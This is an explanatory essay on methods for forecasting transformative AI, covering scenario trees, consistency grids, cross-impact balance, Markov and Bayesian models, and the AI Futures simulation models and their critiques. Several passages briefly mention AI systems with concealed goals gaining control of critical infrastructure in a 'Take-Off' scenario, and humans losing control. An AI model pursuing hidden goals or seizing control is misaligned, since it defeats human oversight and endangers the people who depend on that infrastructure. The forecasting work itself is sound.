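The car study suggests breaking the catch-all into specific possibilities before estimating its probability. The forecaster lists as many omitted possibilities as they can, estimates the probability of each, and adds an allowance for any still missing. Since separate estimates tend to be too high, they should then scale all the branches at that node, including the ones already in the tree, to total 100%. Afterwards they can merge the omitted possibilities into a single branch, which keeps the tree small while still counting their probability.

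The allowance for unlisted events should be larger for forecasts that cover more years. If an important unlisted event has a 5% chance of happening in each three-year period, the chance of at least one over the eight periods to 2050 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A single 5% catch-all branch at the end of the tree would leave out most of that probability.

Past experience can help estimate the probability of the branches left out. Slovic and colleagues note that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, yet engineers rarely calculated the probability of failure for new dams. Investigators of the 1976 Teton Dam collapse blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the dam's problems. A count of past failures includes those with causes no engineer thought of. There is no such count for transformative AI, but a forecaster can check how many of the developments that mattered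 had a branch in AI scenarios written five or ten years ago.

The catch-all also needs its own probability of transformative AI. Suppose the listed branches have 80% of the probability, and futures with transformative AI make up 50 of those 80 percentage points. The forecast could be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on how much of the other 20% leads to transformative AI. Counting the whole catch-all as "no" gives 50%, the bottom of the range, and forecasters are often tempted to do this when a tree consists mostly of routes to transformative AI.

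The forecaster can test how much the tree's layout affects estimates by giving one group a tree with detailed branches for success and a single branch for failure, and giving another group the reverse. If the groups are otherwise alike and their average estimates are 60% and 40%, reporting a more precise figure from either tree would be misleading. When an event from the catch-all branch happens, the forecaster should give it its own branch and check whether the probability left for other unlisted events was too small.

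## Removing inconsistent combinations and keeping a few scenarios

Forecasters can use morphological analysis to start trimming before they have estimated the probabilities that a probability cut-off requires. They only need to identify which answers could not be true together. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method from the 1930s onward to work systematically through every possible combination of a problem's features.

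*On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) describes the steps of morphological analysis and applies them to the discovery of extraterrestrial life. The analyst lists the dimensions of the problem and the values each one can take, then multiplies the numbers of values to count the combinations. In the consistency assessment that follows, the analyst checks every pair of values from different dimensions and deletes every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.

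### A small grid from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster describes the world of 2050 with three dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| AI's ability | Below most workers, level with them, far above them |
| AI's use | A few industries, most industries, nearly all work |
| Large training runs | Allowed, banned worldwide since the early 2030s |

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations and 21 pairs of values. The forecaster decides that three of the pairs are inconsistent:

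- AI is below most workers but does nearly all work. Employers would have little reason to hand over the work. This deletes two combinations.
- AI is far above workers although large training runs have been illegal for almost 20 years. Nobody could have trained it. This deletes three.
- AI is far above workers but only a few industries use it. Too many companies would profit from adopting it. This deletes two, one of which has already gone.

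Twelve combinations are left. The table shows which values for training runs survive in each case:

| AI's ability | A few industries | Most industries | Nearly all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below most workers | Both | Both | Neither |
| Level with them | Both | Both | Both |
| Far above them | Neither | Allowed only | Allowed only |

Twelve futures are still too many to plan around, so the forecaster groups similar ones. The top row could become "AI disappoints" (four combinations). The middle row could be split into "AI assists" (four) and "AI takes over the work" (two), and the bottom row could become "AI races ahead" (two). The forecaster then writes one story for each group, leaving four scenarios.

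AI does nearly all work in three of the 12 remaining scenarios. These counts depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities, as with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list of 22 futures, so three out of 12 doesn't mean transformative AI has a 25% chance.

### Why pairs are cheap to check

In a grid this small, the forecaster could have saved time by reading through the 18 combinations instead of the 21 pairs. The advantage of pairs appears as the grid grows. With n dimensions of k values each, there are

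n(n − 1)/2 × k² pairs and kⁿ combinations.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the total number of values, while the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The five three-state variables from the earlier tree (compute growth, algorithmic progress and so on) have 90 pairs and 243 combinations in a single period. Over the eight periods to 2050, the five variables become 40 dimensions, with 7,020 pairs and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Checking every pair would take 117 hours at a minute each.

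In the single-period grid, each pair judged inconsistent removes 27 of the 243 combinations, so one mistake can discard many possible futures. The forecaster should therefore delete only impossible pairs and keep unlikely ones. Deleting ten pairs with a 3% chance each could remove almost 30% of the total probability.

Voros ruled out nothing in advance, because nobody knows enough about alien life to say which values conflict. He preferred to examine whole combinations and rule them out one at a time. Forecasters of AI in 2050 partly share this problem. They can reduce it by grading the consistency of each pair of values, as *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) does on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). In that study, the language model Claude generated arguments about each pair, and people made the decisions.

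### Scoring how factors push one another

Two values can be compatible and still be unlikely to last together. Cross-impact balance, a method that dates from 2001, looks for combinations that hold themselves in place. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out the procedure. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. For a given combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from all the other factors. The combination is consistent if every factor is already in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed. In symbols, a combination z is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l,

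Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l),

where Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the push that factor i, in its state zᵢ, gives to state l of factor j.

Take three factors with two states each: AI progress (fast or slow), investment (high or low) and regulation (strict or loose). Suppose the experts decide that fast progress and high investment promote each other with a score of 2, fast progress promotes strict regulation with a score of 1, and strict regulation hinders fast progress with a score of −1. The opposite states push equally hard the other way. The combination of fast progress, high investment and loose regulation then scores as follows:

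| Factor | Assumed state | Its score | Score of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Fast | 2 + 1 = 3 | −3 |
| Investment | High | 2 | −2 |
| Regulation | Loose | −1 | 1 |

Regulation is not independent of progress, because fast progress pushes governments to tighten the rules. Only two of the eight combinations are consistent: fast progress with high investment and strict regulation, and slow progress with low investment and loose regulation.

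In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent. Two of the people, Tom and Ray, share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. A forecaster checking pairs one at a time would probably have missed that connection.

But a consistent combination is one the world tends to settle into, and it may not have settled by 2050. An inconsistent combination such as fast progress with loose regulation could easily last ten years while legislators catch up, and transformative AI could arrive in that time. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) partly addresses this in an analysis that runs from 2025 to 2050. It adds shocks within each period to test whether the consistent scenarios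 survive. It also replaces the human experts with a panel simulated by AI, which makes large sets of scores much cheaper to collect.

Weimer-Jehle's method can also give each scenario a "weight", which resembles a probability. The analyst can start from any combination and repeatedly move inconsistent factors to their highest-scoring states until the combination stops changing or starts to cycle. A scenario's weight is the number of starting combinations that lead to it. Weimer-Jehle notes that different rules for making the moves lead to the same consistent scenarios but can give them different weights, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the weights as probabilities.

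Researchers have applied the older family of cross-impact methods to AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reports a study that found four clusters of futures. In the first, AI progresses slowly and spreads widely while countries turn inwards. In the second, progress is moderate and power passes to leading AI companies. In the third, progress is also moderate, but many weaker systems spread through the economy. In the fourth, progress is fast and centralised, and begins in a non-Western country.

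### Scenario sets for AI

The largest of these grids for AI comes from Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. It has 14 dimensions, including how fast AI's abilities grow, which region leads and how strong international governance is. Kilian and colleagues count 47 values across these dimensions, but the per-dimension counts they multiply to get 15,116,544 combinations add up to 46. At a minute each, reading every combination would take nearly 29 years, while reading the 981 pairs of values would take about 16 hours.

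A survey of AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums received 79 responses about how likely the values were and 42 about their impact. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pairs of values into groups, which were the basis for four scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

The ratings are a weak basis for a forecast. Respondents rated the likelihood of powerful general AI at 42% within 20 years, 66% in 20 to 40 years and 43% in more than 40 years. These add up to 151%, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive answers. Respondents also rated each value separately, and Kilian and colleagues scored a pair by averaging its two ratings. A very rapid jump in ability (45%) paired with arrival within 20 years (42%) therefore scores 43.5%, whether or not one makes the other more likely.

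*AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) describes a much smaller grid, which officials and more than 70 experts used in 2023 to build a first set of scenarios. They chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and two extremes for each, which made 32 combinations. Checking which extremes were consistent with one another left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so the other eight were not dropped for being unlikely.

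The 2026 update separates job losses from adoption, which brings the number of uncertainties to six, and scores each from 1 to 5. AI progress slows in the "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" scenarios. It continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", where AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems with concealed goals gain control of critical infrastructure.

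Even the lowest level on the capability scale means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026, so none of the five scenarios describes a complete halt in AI progress. The Government Office for Science also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption, and that this could be wrong. The forecaster with the small grid assumed this more strongly by deleting the futures in which very capable AI stays in a few industries. Anyone who expects law, cost or public distrust to keep AI out of most industries for decades would want to restore those futures.

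The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published its scenarios in 2025. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine yes-or-no ones, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development. It left out factors that would matter mostly through their effects on the others, including a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan. The nine factors make 512 combinations. CFG removed those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised the results with help from 20 outside experts.

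CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits, and the two endings are a modest but useful technology and a wave of cyberattacks using freely available models. The other four are "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". CFG wrote all five year by year, as narrative forecasts such as *AI 2027* do.

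| Scenario set | Dimensions | Pairs of values | Combinations | Final scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 981 | 15,116,544 | 4 |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5 | 40 | 32 | 5 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 6 | 375 | 15,625 | 5 |
| CFG | 9 | 144 | 512 | 5, with two endings each |

Forecasters can also handle a large grid by assessing each factor separately. Hua and Belfield did this for European competition law, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios. Their five factors had 486 possible combinations. This approach can miss how factors change each other's effects. For example, someone might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

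### Deletions that a forecaster could not make

CFG gives four examples of its deletions, which together would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Only two rest on a claim about what can happen. CFG considered a US-China AI arms race unrealistic unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, and it also removed a three-way conflict, described below.

The other two deletions concern relevance. CFG left out futures in which powerful models are freely available but there is no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. It also left out futures in which AI can't speed up research and nobody has solved the problem of aligning very capable systems, since the problem would then be less pressing. These two deletions account for 126 of the 302 combinations removed. A policy adviser can reasonably leave these futures out, but a forecaster adding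 up probabilities needs to include every future that could happen.

Checking only pairs of conditions can miss a conflict among three. For example, one developer could be at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer could be less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there could be no international agreement on AI. Any two of these can be true together, but all three seem impossible, because if no American developer has a year's lead over China, the developer with the big lead would have to be an international consortium, which would require an international agreement.

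But a Chinese developer could also be a year ahead of everyone else. That would satisfy all three conditions as CFG words them, so the deletion removes a possible future that is close to the fourth cluster in the cross-impact study.

Checking every group of three values would catch more conflicts, but it can take more work than checking every full combination. CFG's nine factors have 672 such groups and only 512 combinations, so a forecaster worried about three-way conflicts in a grid of this size might as well read all the combinations. In a larger grid, it is more practical to check the pairs first and then look for conflicts among three or more values in the remaining combinations.

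### Searching for sequences of events

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance produce end states but don't describe how the world reaches them. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that searches for sequences of events instead. Its two case studies concern wars and shipping routes rather than AI.

The user describes the starting situation, the actors and what they want, and the events that could happen. Each event has effects and conditions that must hold before it can occur. The user also limits the length of a sequence, to five events in both case studies. The program finds the sequences within that limit that follow its rules and returns one for each outcome.

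Abdelwahed and colleagues explain the rules with a simplified version of a 1972 exercise at the oil company Shell. The program accepts a sequence in which war breaks out, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, and a cartel of oil producers responds with an embargo. It rejects the sequence if the cartel splits while the embargo is in force, because only a united cartel could maintain an embargo. It also rejects actions that serve no purpose for the actor and events that lead to nothing else.

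The study of wars covered six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair could be at war or not, giving 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, the program found only eight outcomes reachable within five events under the rules. Five pairs were at war in at least one of these outcomes. Over the next five years, three wars broke out among the six countries, all between pairs among those five.

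Someone choosing five pairs at random would have included all three wars only about 2% of the time. But that figure overstates how well the program predicted the wars, because some pairs were obviously more likely to fight than others, and the researchers built the program after the wars had started. In the shipping study, the program found both the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

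A forecaster of transformative AI would have to change two of the rules. The program discards the outcome the user expects, because it is meant to challenge expectations, but that outcome may well be the most likely one. It also treats sequences with the same outcome as equivalent, so an early cap on training runs could count as the same as a late one. The user could fix this by making the order of events part of the outcome. A limit of five events would also be very tight for a forecast that runs to 2050.

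### Scenarios without probabilities

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it, and the Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work. Adding likelihoods afterwards would be difficult. The Government Office's scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%, unlike those of a tree's branches.

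CFG doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so readers can't easily update them as events unfold. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A forecaster who had given "Plateau" a 30% probability could now lower that figure and raise the others.

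Estimating each dimension separately, multiplying, deleting the inconsistent combinations and scaling up the rest can change the forecaster's original estimates. Suppose the forecaster with the small grid gives the three levels of AI's ability probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the three levels of AI's use the same probabilities, and a ban on training runs 20%. The three deletions remove 22.2% of the probability. After rescaling, the chance that AI does nearly all work falls from 30% to 25%, although the forecaster may have already accounted for the inconsistencies when choosing 30%. Estimating conditional probabilities for the surviving combinations avoids this problem, but requires much of the same work as building a tree.

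The usual reply is that scenarios are for preparation rather than prediction. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich et al., 2025) reviewed 59 papers and found five main purposes for scenarios, such as anticipating risks and learning what the people affected want. None of the five was estimating how likely a future is. Shell's managers had worked through a similar disruption before the 1973 oil embargo, and they did not need to have predicted the embargo to benefit from that exercise.

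Sarma and colleagues make the same case for AI. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and plans for difficult scenarios often prove useful in easier ones. This is a good reason to write scenarios, especially when a precaution is cheap or helps in all of them, but it is less convincing when the precaution is expensive and helps in only one. A government deciding whether to spend billions on preparing for "Take-Off" needs to know whether its probability is closer to 2% or 40%.

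### Can clusters of expert opinion forecast?

Convergence Analysis argues that scenarios built from expert forecasts, such as those of Kilian and colleagues, can be no more accurate than those forecasts. But scenarios made by clustering the forecasts could be more accurate if experts disagree about the current situation but agree about what follows from it.

Suppose two experts both give transformative AI by 2050 a 90% chance if current methods keep improving with scale, and a 40% chance if they don't. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the methods will keep improving, and the other thinks 20%. Their overall forecasts are 80% and 50%, which average to 65%, but that average doesn't show that they disagree only about scaling. Keeping two scenarios, one where the methods keep improving and one where they don't, would show the forecasts they share. Once it became clear which scenario was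 correct, both experts would move to 90% or both to 40%.

Kilian and colleagues could not have captured this kind of agreement, because they asked about each value separately. Their 14 dimensions also form 91 pairs, so experts would have to agree about many relationships. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk is discouraging, because the sceptics and the concerned experts disagreed most about what would follow from the same events. But that dispute was about extinction, and experts may agree more about what drives AI progress.

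Question wording is another obstacle. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same milestone differently can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years, and conditional questions could be just as sensitive. Researchers could test this by asking experts each conditional question in two wordings, and then build clusters only from the relationships the experts agree on both times.

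## Merging paths and simulating them with a model

Cut-offs and consistency checks shrink a tree by removing futures. Merging shrinks it while keeping them all, because the forecaster treats different paths as one when they lead to the same situation. Suppose one path reaches 2035 through a chip shortage and a recovery, another reaches it through steady growth, and both arrive with the same chips, methods and laws. If what happens next depends only on the present situation, the two paths have the same prospects, and the forecaster has to estimate those prospects only once. Mathematicians call this the Markov property:

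P(next situation | whole history) = P(next situation | present situation).

### Ninety probabilities instead of 10¹⁹

The tree with five three-state variables has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ paths over the eight periods to 2050, but only 243 possible situations in any one period. After merging, the forecaster needs the probability of moving from each situation to each of the others. If the same rules apply in every period, there are 243 × 242 = 58,806 probabilities, which would still take about 980 hours to estimate at a minute each.

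Most of that work disappears if each variable responds to only a few of the others. In the scheme below, each one depends on its own last value and on one other variable:

| Variable | Also depends on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | Supply shocks | Data centres need chips and electricity |
| Algorithmic progress | Compute growth | Researchers need computing power for experiments |
| Automation of AI research | Algorithmic progress | Better methods make AI more capable |
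| Regulation | Automation of AI research | Governments react to powerful AI |
| Supply shocks | Regulation | Export controls can cause shortages |

Each variable then has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of earlier values, and each combination needs two numbers. That makes 18 numbers per variable and 90 in total.

| What the next values depend on | Probabilities needed | Time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
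| The whole history | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 23 trillion years |
| The present situation, with the five variables moving together | 58,806 | 980 hours |
| The present situation, with each variable moving separately | 2,430 | 41 hours |
| Each variable's own last value and one other | 90 | 1.5 hours |

The scheme leaves out the direct effect of automated research on algorithmic progress, which many forecasters consider the most important link. Adding it would raise the count of numbers needed for algorithmic progress from 18 to 54, and the total to 126, so a few extra links are manageable. Forecasters could also let the rules change from one period to the next, which would take 640 numbers.

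### Carrying the probabilities forward

Once the forecaster has these numbers, a computer can work through the periods one at a time. The probability of each situation in the next period is the sum, over all the present situations, of

P(present situation) × P(next situation | present situation).

A smaller example with invented numbers has only one variable, how much of AI research is automated, which starts at "little". In each three-year period, it has a 50% chance of moving from "little" to "about half", and a 40% chance of moving from "about half" to "nearly all". Once AI does nearly all the research, transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving in each later period.

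| End of | Little | About half | Nearly all | Transformative AI has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2032 | 25% | 55% | 20% | 0% |
| 2038 | 6% | 34% | 43% | 17% |
| 2044 | 2% | 16% | 40% | 43% |
| 2050 | 0.4% | 6% | 28% | 65% |

The forecast for 2050 is 65%. The computer never lists a path, and each extra period adds only one row. With 243 situations, the calculation takes about 59,000 multiplications per period, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

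### The history that merging forgets

In this example, a world where AI has been doing half of the research since 2029 has the same chance of moving on in 2045 as a world that reached that stage in 2044. Most people would take 15 years without movement as a sign of some obstacle.

Suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether the step from half to nearly all is easy, with a 70% chance in each period, or hard, with a 10% chance, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 40%, so the merged calculation gives a 0.6⁵ = 8% chance of still being stuck after five periods. The correct figure is

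0.5 × 0.3⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.30.

The merged forecast leaves out most of the futures in which AI stalls. The forecaster can restore them by adding "easy or hard" to the description of the present situation, which doubles the number of situations.

The five-variable scheme leaves out much more of each path's history, including whether governments have already tried strict rules and repealed them, how many chip shortages have occurred, and whether a cap on training runs came before or after AI learned to do AI research. A forecaster who thinks one of these matters has to add it as a variable, and with each added variable, fewer paths can be merged.

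### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that stores assumptions like these. It has a circle for each variable, arrows from each variable to the ones it directly influences, and a table of conditional probabilities for each circle. The arrows cannot form a loop. If the parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it, the probability of any combination of values is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

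This is the chain rule with the irrelevant conditions left out. Shenoy's medical example has three circles (disease, pathological state and symptom) and two arrows. Because no arrow runs from the disease to the symptom, the example needs five probabilities instead of seven.

In the five-variable scheme, the influences form a loop that starts and ends at compute growth. The forecaster removes the loop by drawing each variable once per period, so that all the arrows point forward in time. A computer can also use the finished network to infer earlier events from later ones. If governments turn out to have strict rules in 2035, for example, it can calculate how much this raises the probability that AI was already doing most AI research in 2032.

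The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which Clarke, Cottier and colleagues summarized in a 2022 report, is one of the largest attempts to map AI's future this way. It grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main disagreements in AI safety. The team built its model in Analytica, a program that combines diagrams with calculations. Separate parts cover what we can learn about machine intelligence from analogies, the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast AI would improve afterwards, whether trained systems would develop goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control.

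The part about timing comes closest to a calculation. It compares the computing power a project could afford with the amount needed for each route, such as scaling up current methods, imitating evolution or simulating a brain. The software could also combine probabilities for the rest of the model, but the report mostly explains the structure. It gives no overall date for high-level machine intelligence and no overall probability of catastrophe.

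Merging solved the problem of counting paths, but the team still needed a number for every arrow, and many arrows connect things that nobody has measured. The diagram is probably most useful for its original purpose of locating disagreements.

### Quantities instead of events

Three states describe a variable like compute growth only crudely, since "fast" could mean threefold or tenfold growth a year. A simulation model uses the growth rate itself and replaces the probability tables with formulas.

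Take AI's time horizon, which reached about three hours in April 2026 at an 80% success rate. If it doubles every d months, and AI needs a horizon of H hours to replace programmers, the wait is

d × log₂(H / 3) months.

Nobody knows d or H, so the forecaster gives each a range and lets a computer draw values at random. Five draws might look like this, counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Run | Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings | AI replaces programmers |
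|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 1 month | 5.8 | March 2028 |
| 2 | 4 months | 1 year | 9.4 | May 2029 |
| 3 | 6 months | 1 year | 9.4 | December 2030 |
| 4 | 6 months | 100 years | 16.0 | April 2034 |
| 5 | 12 months | 100 years | 16.0 | April 2042 |

Three of the five runs finish by the end of 2030, so the estimate for that date is 60%. This is Monte Carlo simulation, and forecasters normally use thousands of runs. The typical error from using a limited number of runs, n, is

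√(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the probability. For a probability near 50%, that comes to about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.5 with 10,000. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula. A model with 50 variables needs no more runs than a model with five, which is how simulation escapes the exponential growth of the tree.

Each run also keeps its sampled values from beginning to end. A run with a long doubling time is slow throughout, so the simulation preserves the futures in which progress stalls, which a merged tree tends to lose.

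### Models built on computing power

Most simulation models of AI start from computing power. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs each second to predict AGI by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimated the computing power needed to train an AI comparable to a human brain, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. It estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

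Tom Davidson's takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over research tasks and so speeds up its own development. With his original settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated figures it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster with a hand-built tree would have had to reconsider hundreds of branches to make the same correction.

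### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside its narrative forecast *AI 2027*. One version extrapolated time horizons to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly meaning AI that far outperforms an AI company's best programmers. With median settings, it gave September 2028 if horizons kept doubling at a steady rate and January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last.

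A physicist who blogs as titotal attacked the model that June in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was the accelerating curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all of them is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years. The date is the same whether AI starts with one-minute or one-hour tasks, so AI's current ability hardly affects it. Replacing the 10% with 5%, however, would double the wait to 90 months. The model varied other inputs but used 10% in every accelerating run, so its range of dates understated the forecasters' real uncertainty.

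The critique also found that the curve, extended backwards, fitted METR's measurements of earlier AI systems badly. Several other curves would fit the few available measurements about as well but give very different dates.

The forecasters corrected some errors but rejected the broader conclusion. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, said nobody had published a better forecast, and challenged critics to produce one. At first they did not expect the criticism to change their overall median much, but they later added that it plausibly would.

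They also defended the accelerating curve. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, they argued, its horizon must become infinite at some point, and a steady exponential never does. In a toy model of how this could happen, AI starts a task ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person makes faster progress and eventually overtakes it. Once AI makes progress at least as fast as the person, no task is long enough for the person to catch up.

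Another physicist, replying on the AI Futures Project's blog, pointed out that AI does not need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A programmer with a 40-year career might spend ten of them programming, so a reliable ten-year horizon would already be beyond any human programmer. Chess programs passed the best players long ago and have kept improving without becoming infinitely good.

This objection seems right, but it doesn't settle when horizons might start to grow faster. The choice of growth curve still matters a great deal in the model that replaced this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found that switching to a steady exponential moved his date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. Another user, starting from the website's default settings, got 2042.

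### Inside the AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, came out in December 2025. Its main inputs are the leading AI company's computing power, its human workforce, and estimates of how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving. Three relationships do most of the work:

- Effective compute = training compute × software efficiency
- Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
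- Growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Effective compute measures how capable AI is as the amount of computing power needed to match it with today's methods. As it rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Experiment throughput depends on both the amount of coding and the computing power available for experiments. Neither can fully replace the other, so a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. Coding also has diminishing returns, and by default four times as much coding in parallel counts as only twice as much.

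Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the original version of the model, the best researchers had 3.7 times as much of it as the median researcher. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a company that has doubled its software efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

The loop closes because better software raises effective compute, which makes AI better at research. The model tracks several milestones along the way:

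| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research, and human researchers are obsolete |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

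The pace of progress after full automation depends on whether improvements in taste outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings, better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about 26 years at that rate, but just over three years if each took 30% less time than the one before. Computing power also keeps growing in the model, so simulated progress is usually faster than the 26-year figure suggests.

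To produce a forecast, the computer draws a full set of parameters, simulates the years into the 2050s and beyond, and records when each milestone arrives. It repeats this many times. The median date for a milestone is the date by which half the runs have reached it, and the probability of reaching it by the end of 2050 is the share of runs that have done so by then.

Forecasters can also use the runs to estimate conditional probabilities they hadn't planned to ask about. In 17% of all simulations, taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as sharply as in the old *AI 2027* model. Among simulations where superhuman coders arrive in 2027, the figure is 35%. With a tree, forecasters would have had to judge that second probability separately.

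Only some of the parameters come from data, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Lifland estimated that an automated coder would need a time horizon of 125 years, while Kokotajlo estimated three years. With horizons doubling every 5.5 months, that difference alone would put their forecasts about two and a half years apart.

The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030, and kept a 6% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2050.

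### Why the dates kept moving

With median settings, the new model forecast superhuman coders in December 2031, five years later than the old model with its accelerating curve. Correcting the model changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. About two of the five years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug had exaggerated AI's contribution. Three other changes added a year each: including the computing power needed for experiments, assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, and updating the parameter estimates.

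In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier in response to new evidence. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

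By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, since nobody could say which horizon an automated coder would need. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to set the required capability, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. That gives

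log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months = 21 months,

or about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

Each forecaster weighted the three methods and combined them. Kokotajlo became more confident when all three gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is fairly weak confirmation, because he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously steered towards their existing views.

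The largest shift came in November, after METR's estimate for Anthropic. Among the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simulations that also matched a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May had slower growth and a later median date, although adding that condition made AI's contribution appear to have jumped in six months. Simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

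### What a six-week delay is worth

Because the model has explicit variables for computing power, training and research, forecasters can change one and see what happens. A recent decision by Anthropic provided a good test. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January.

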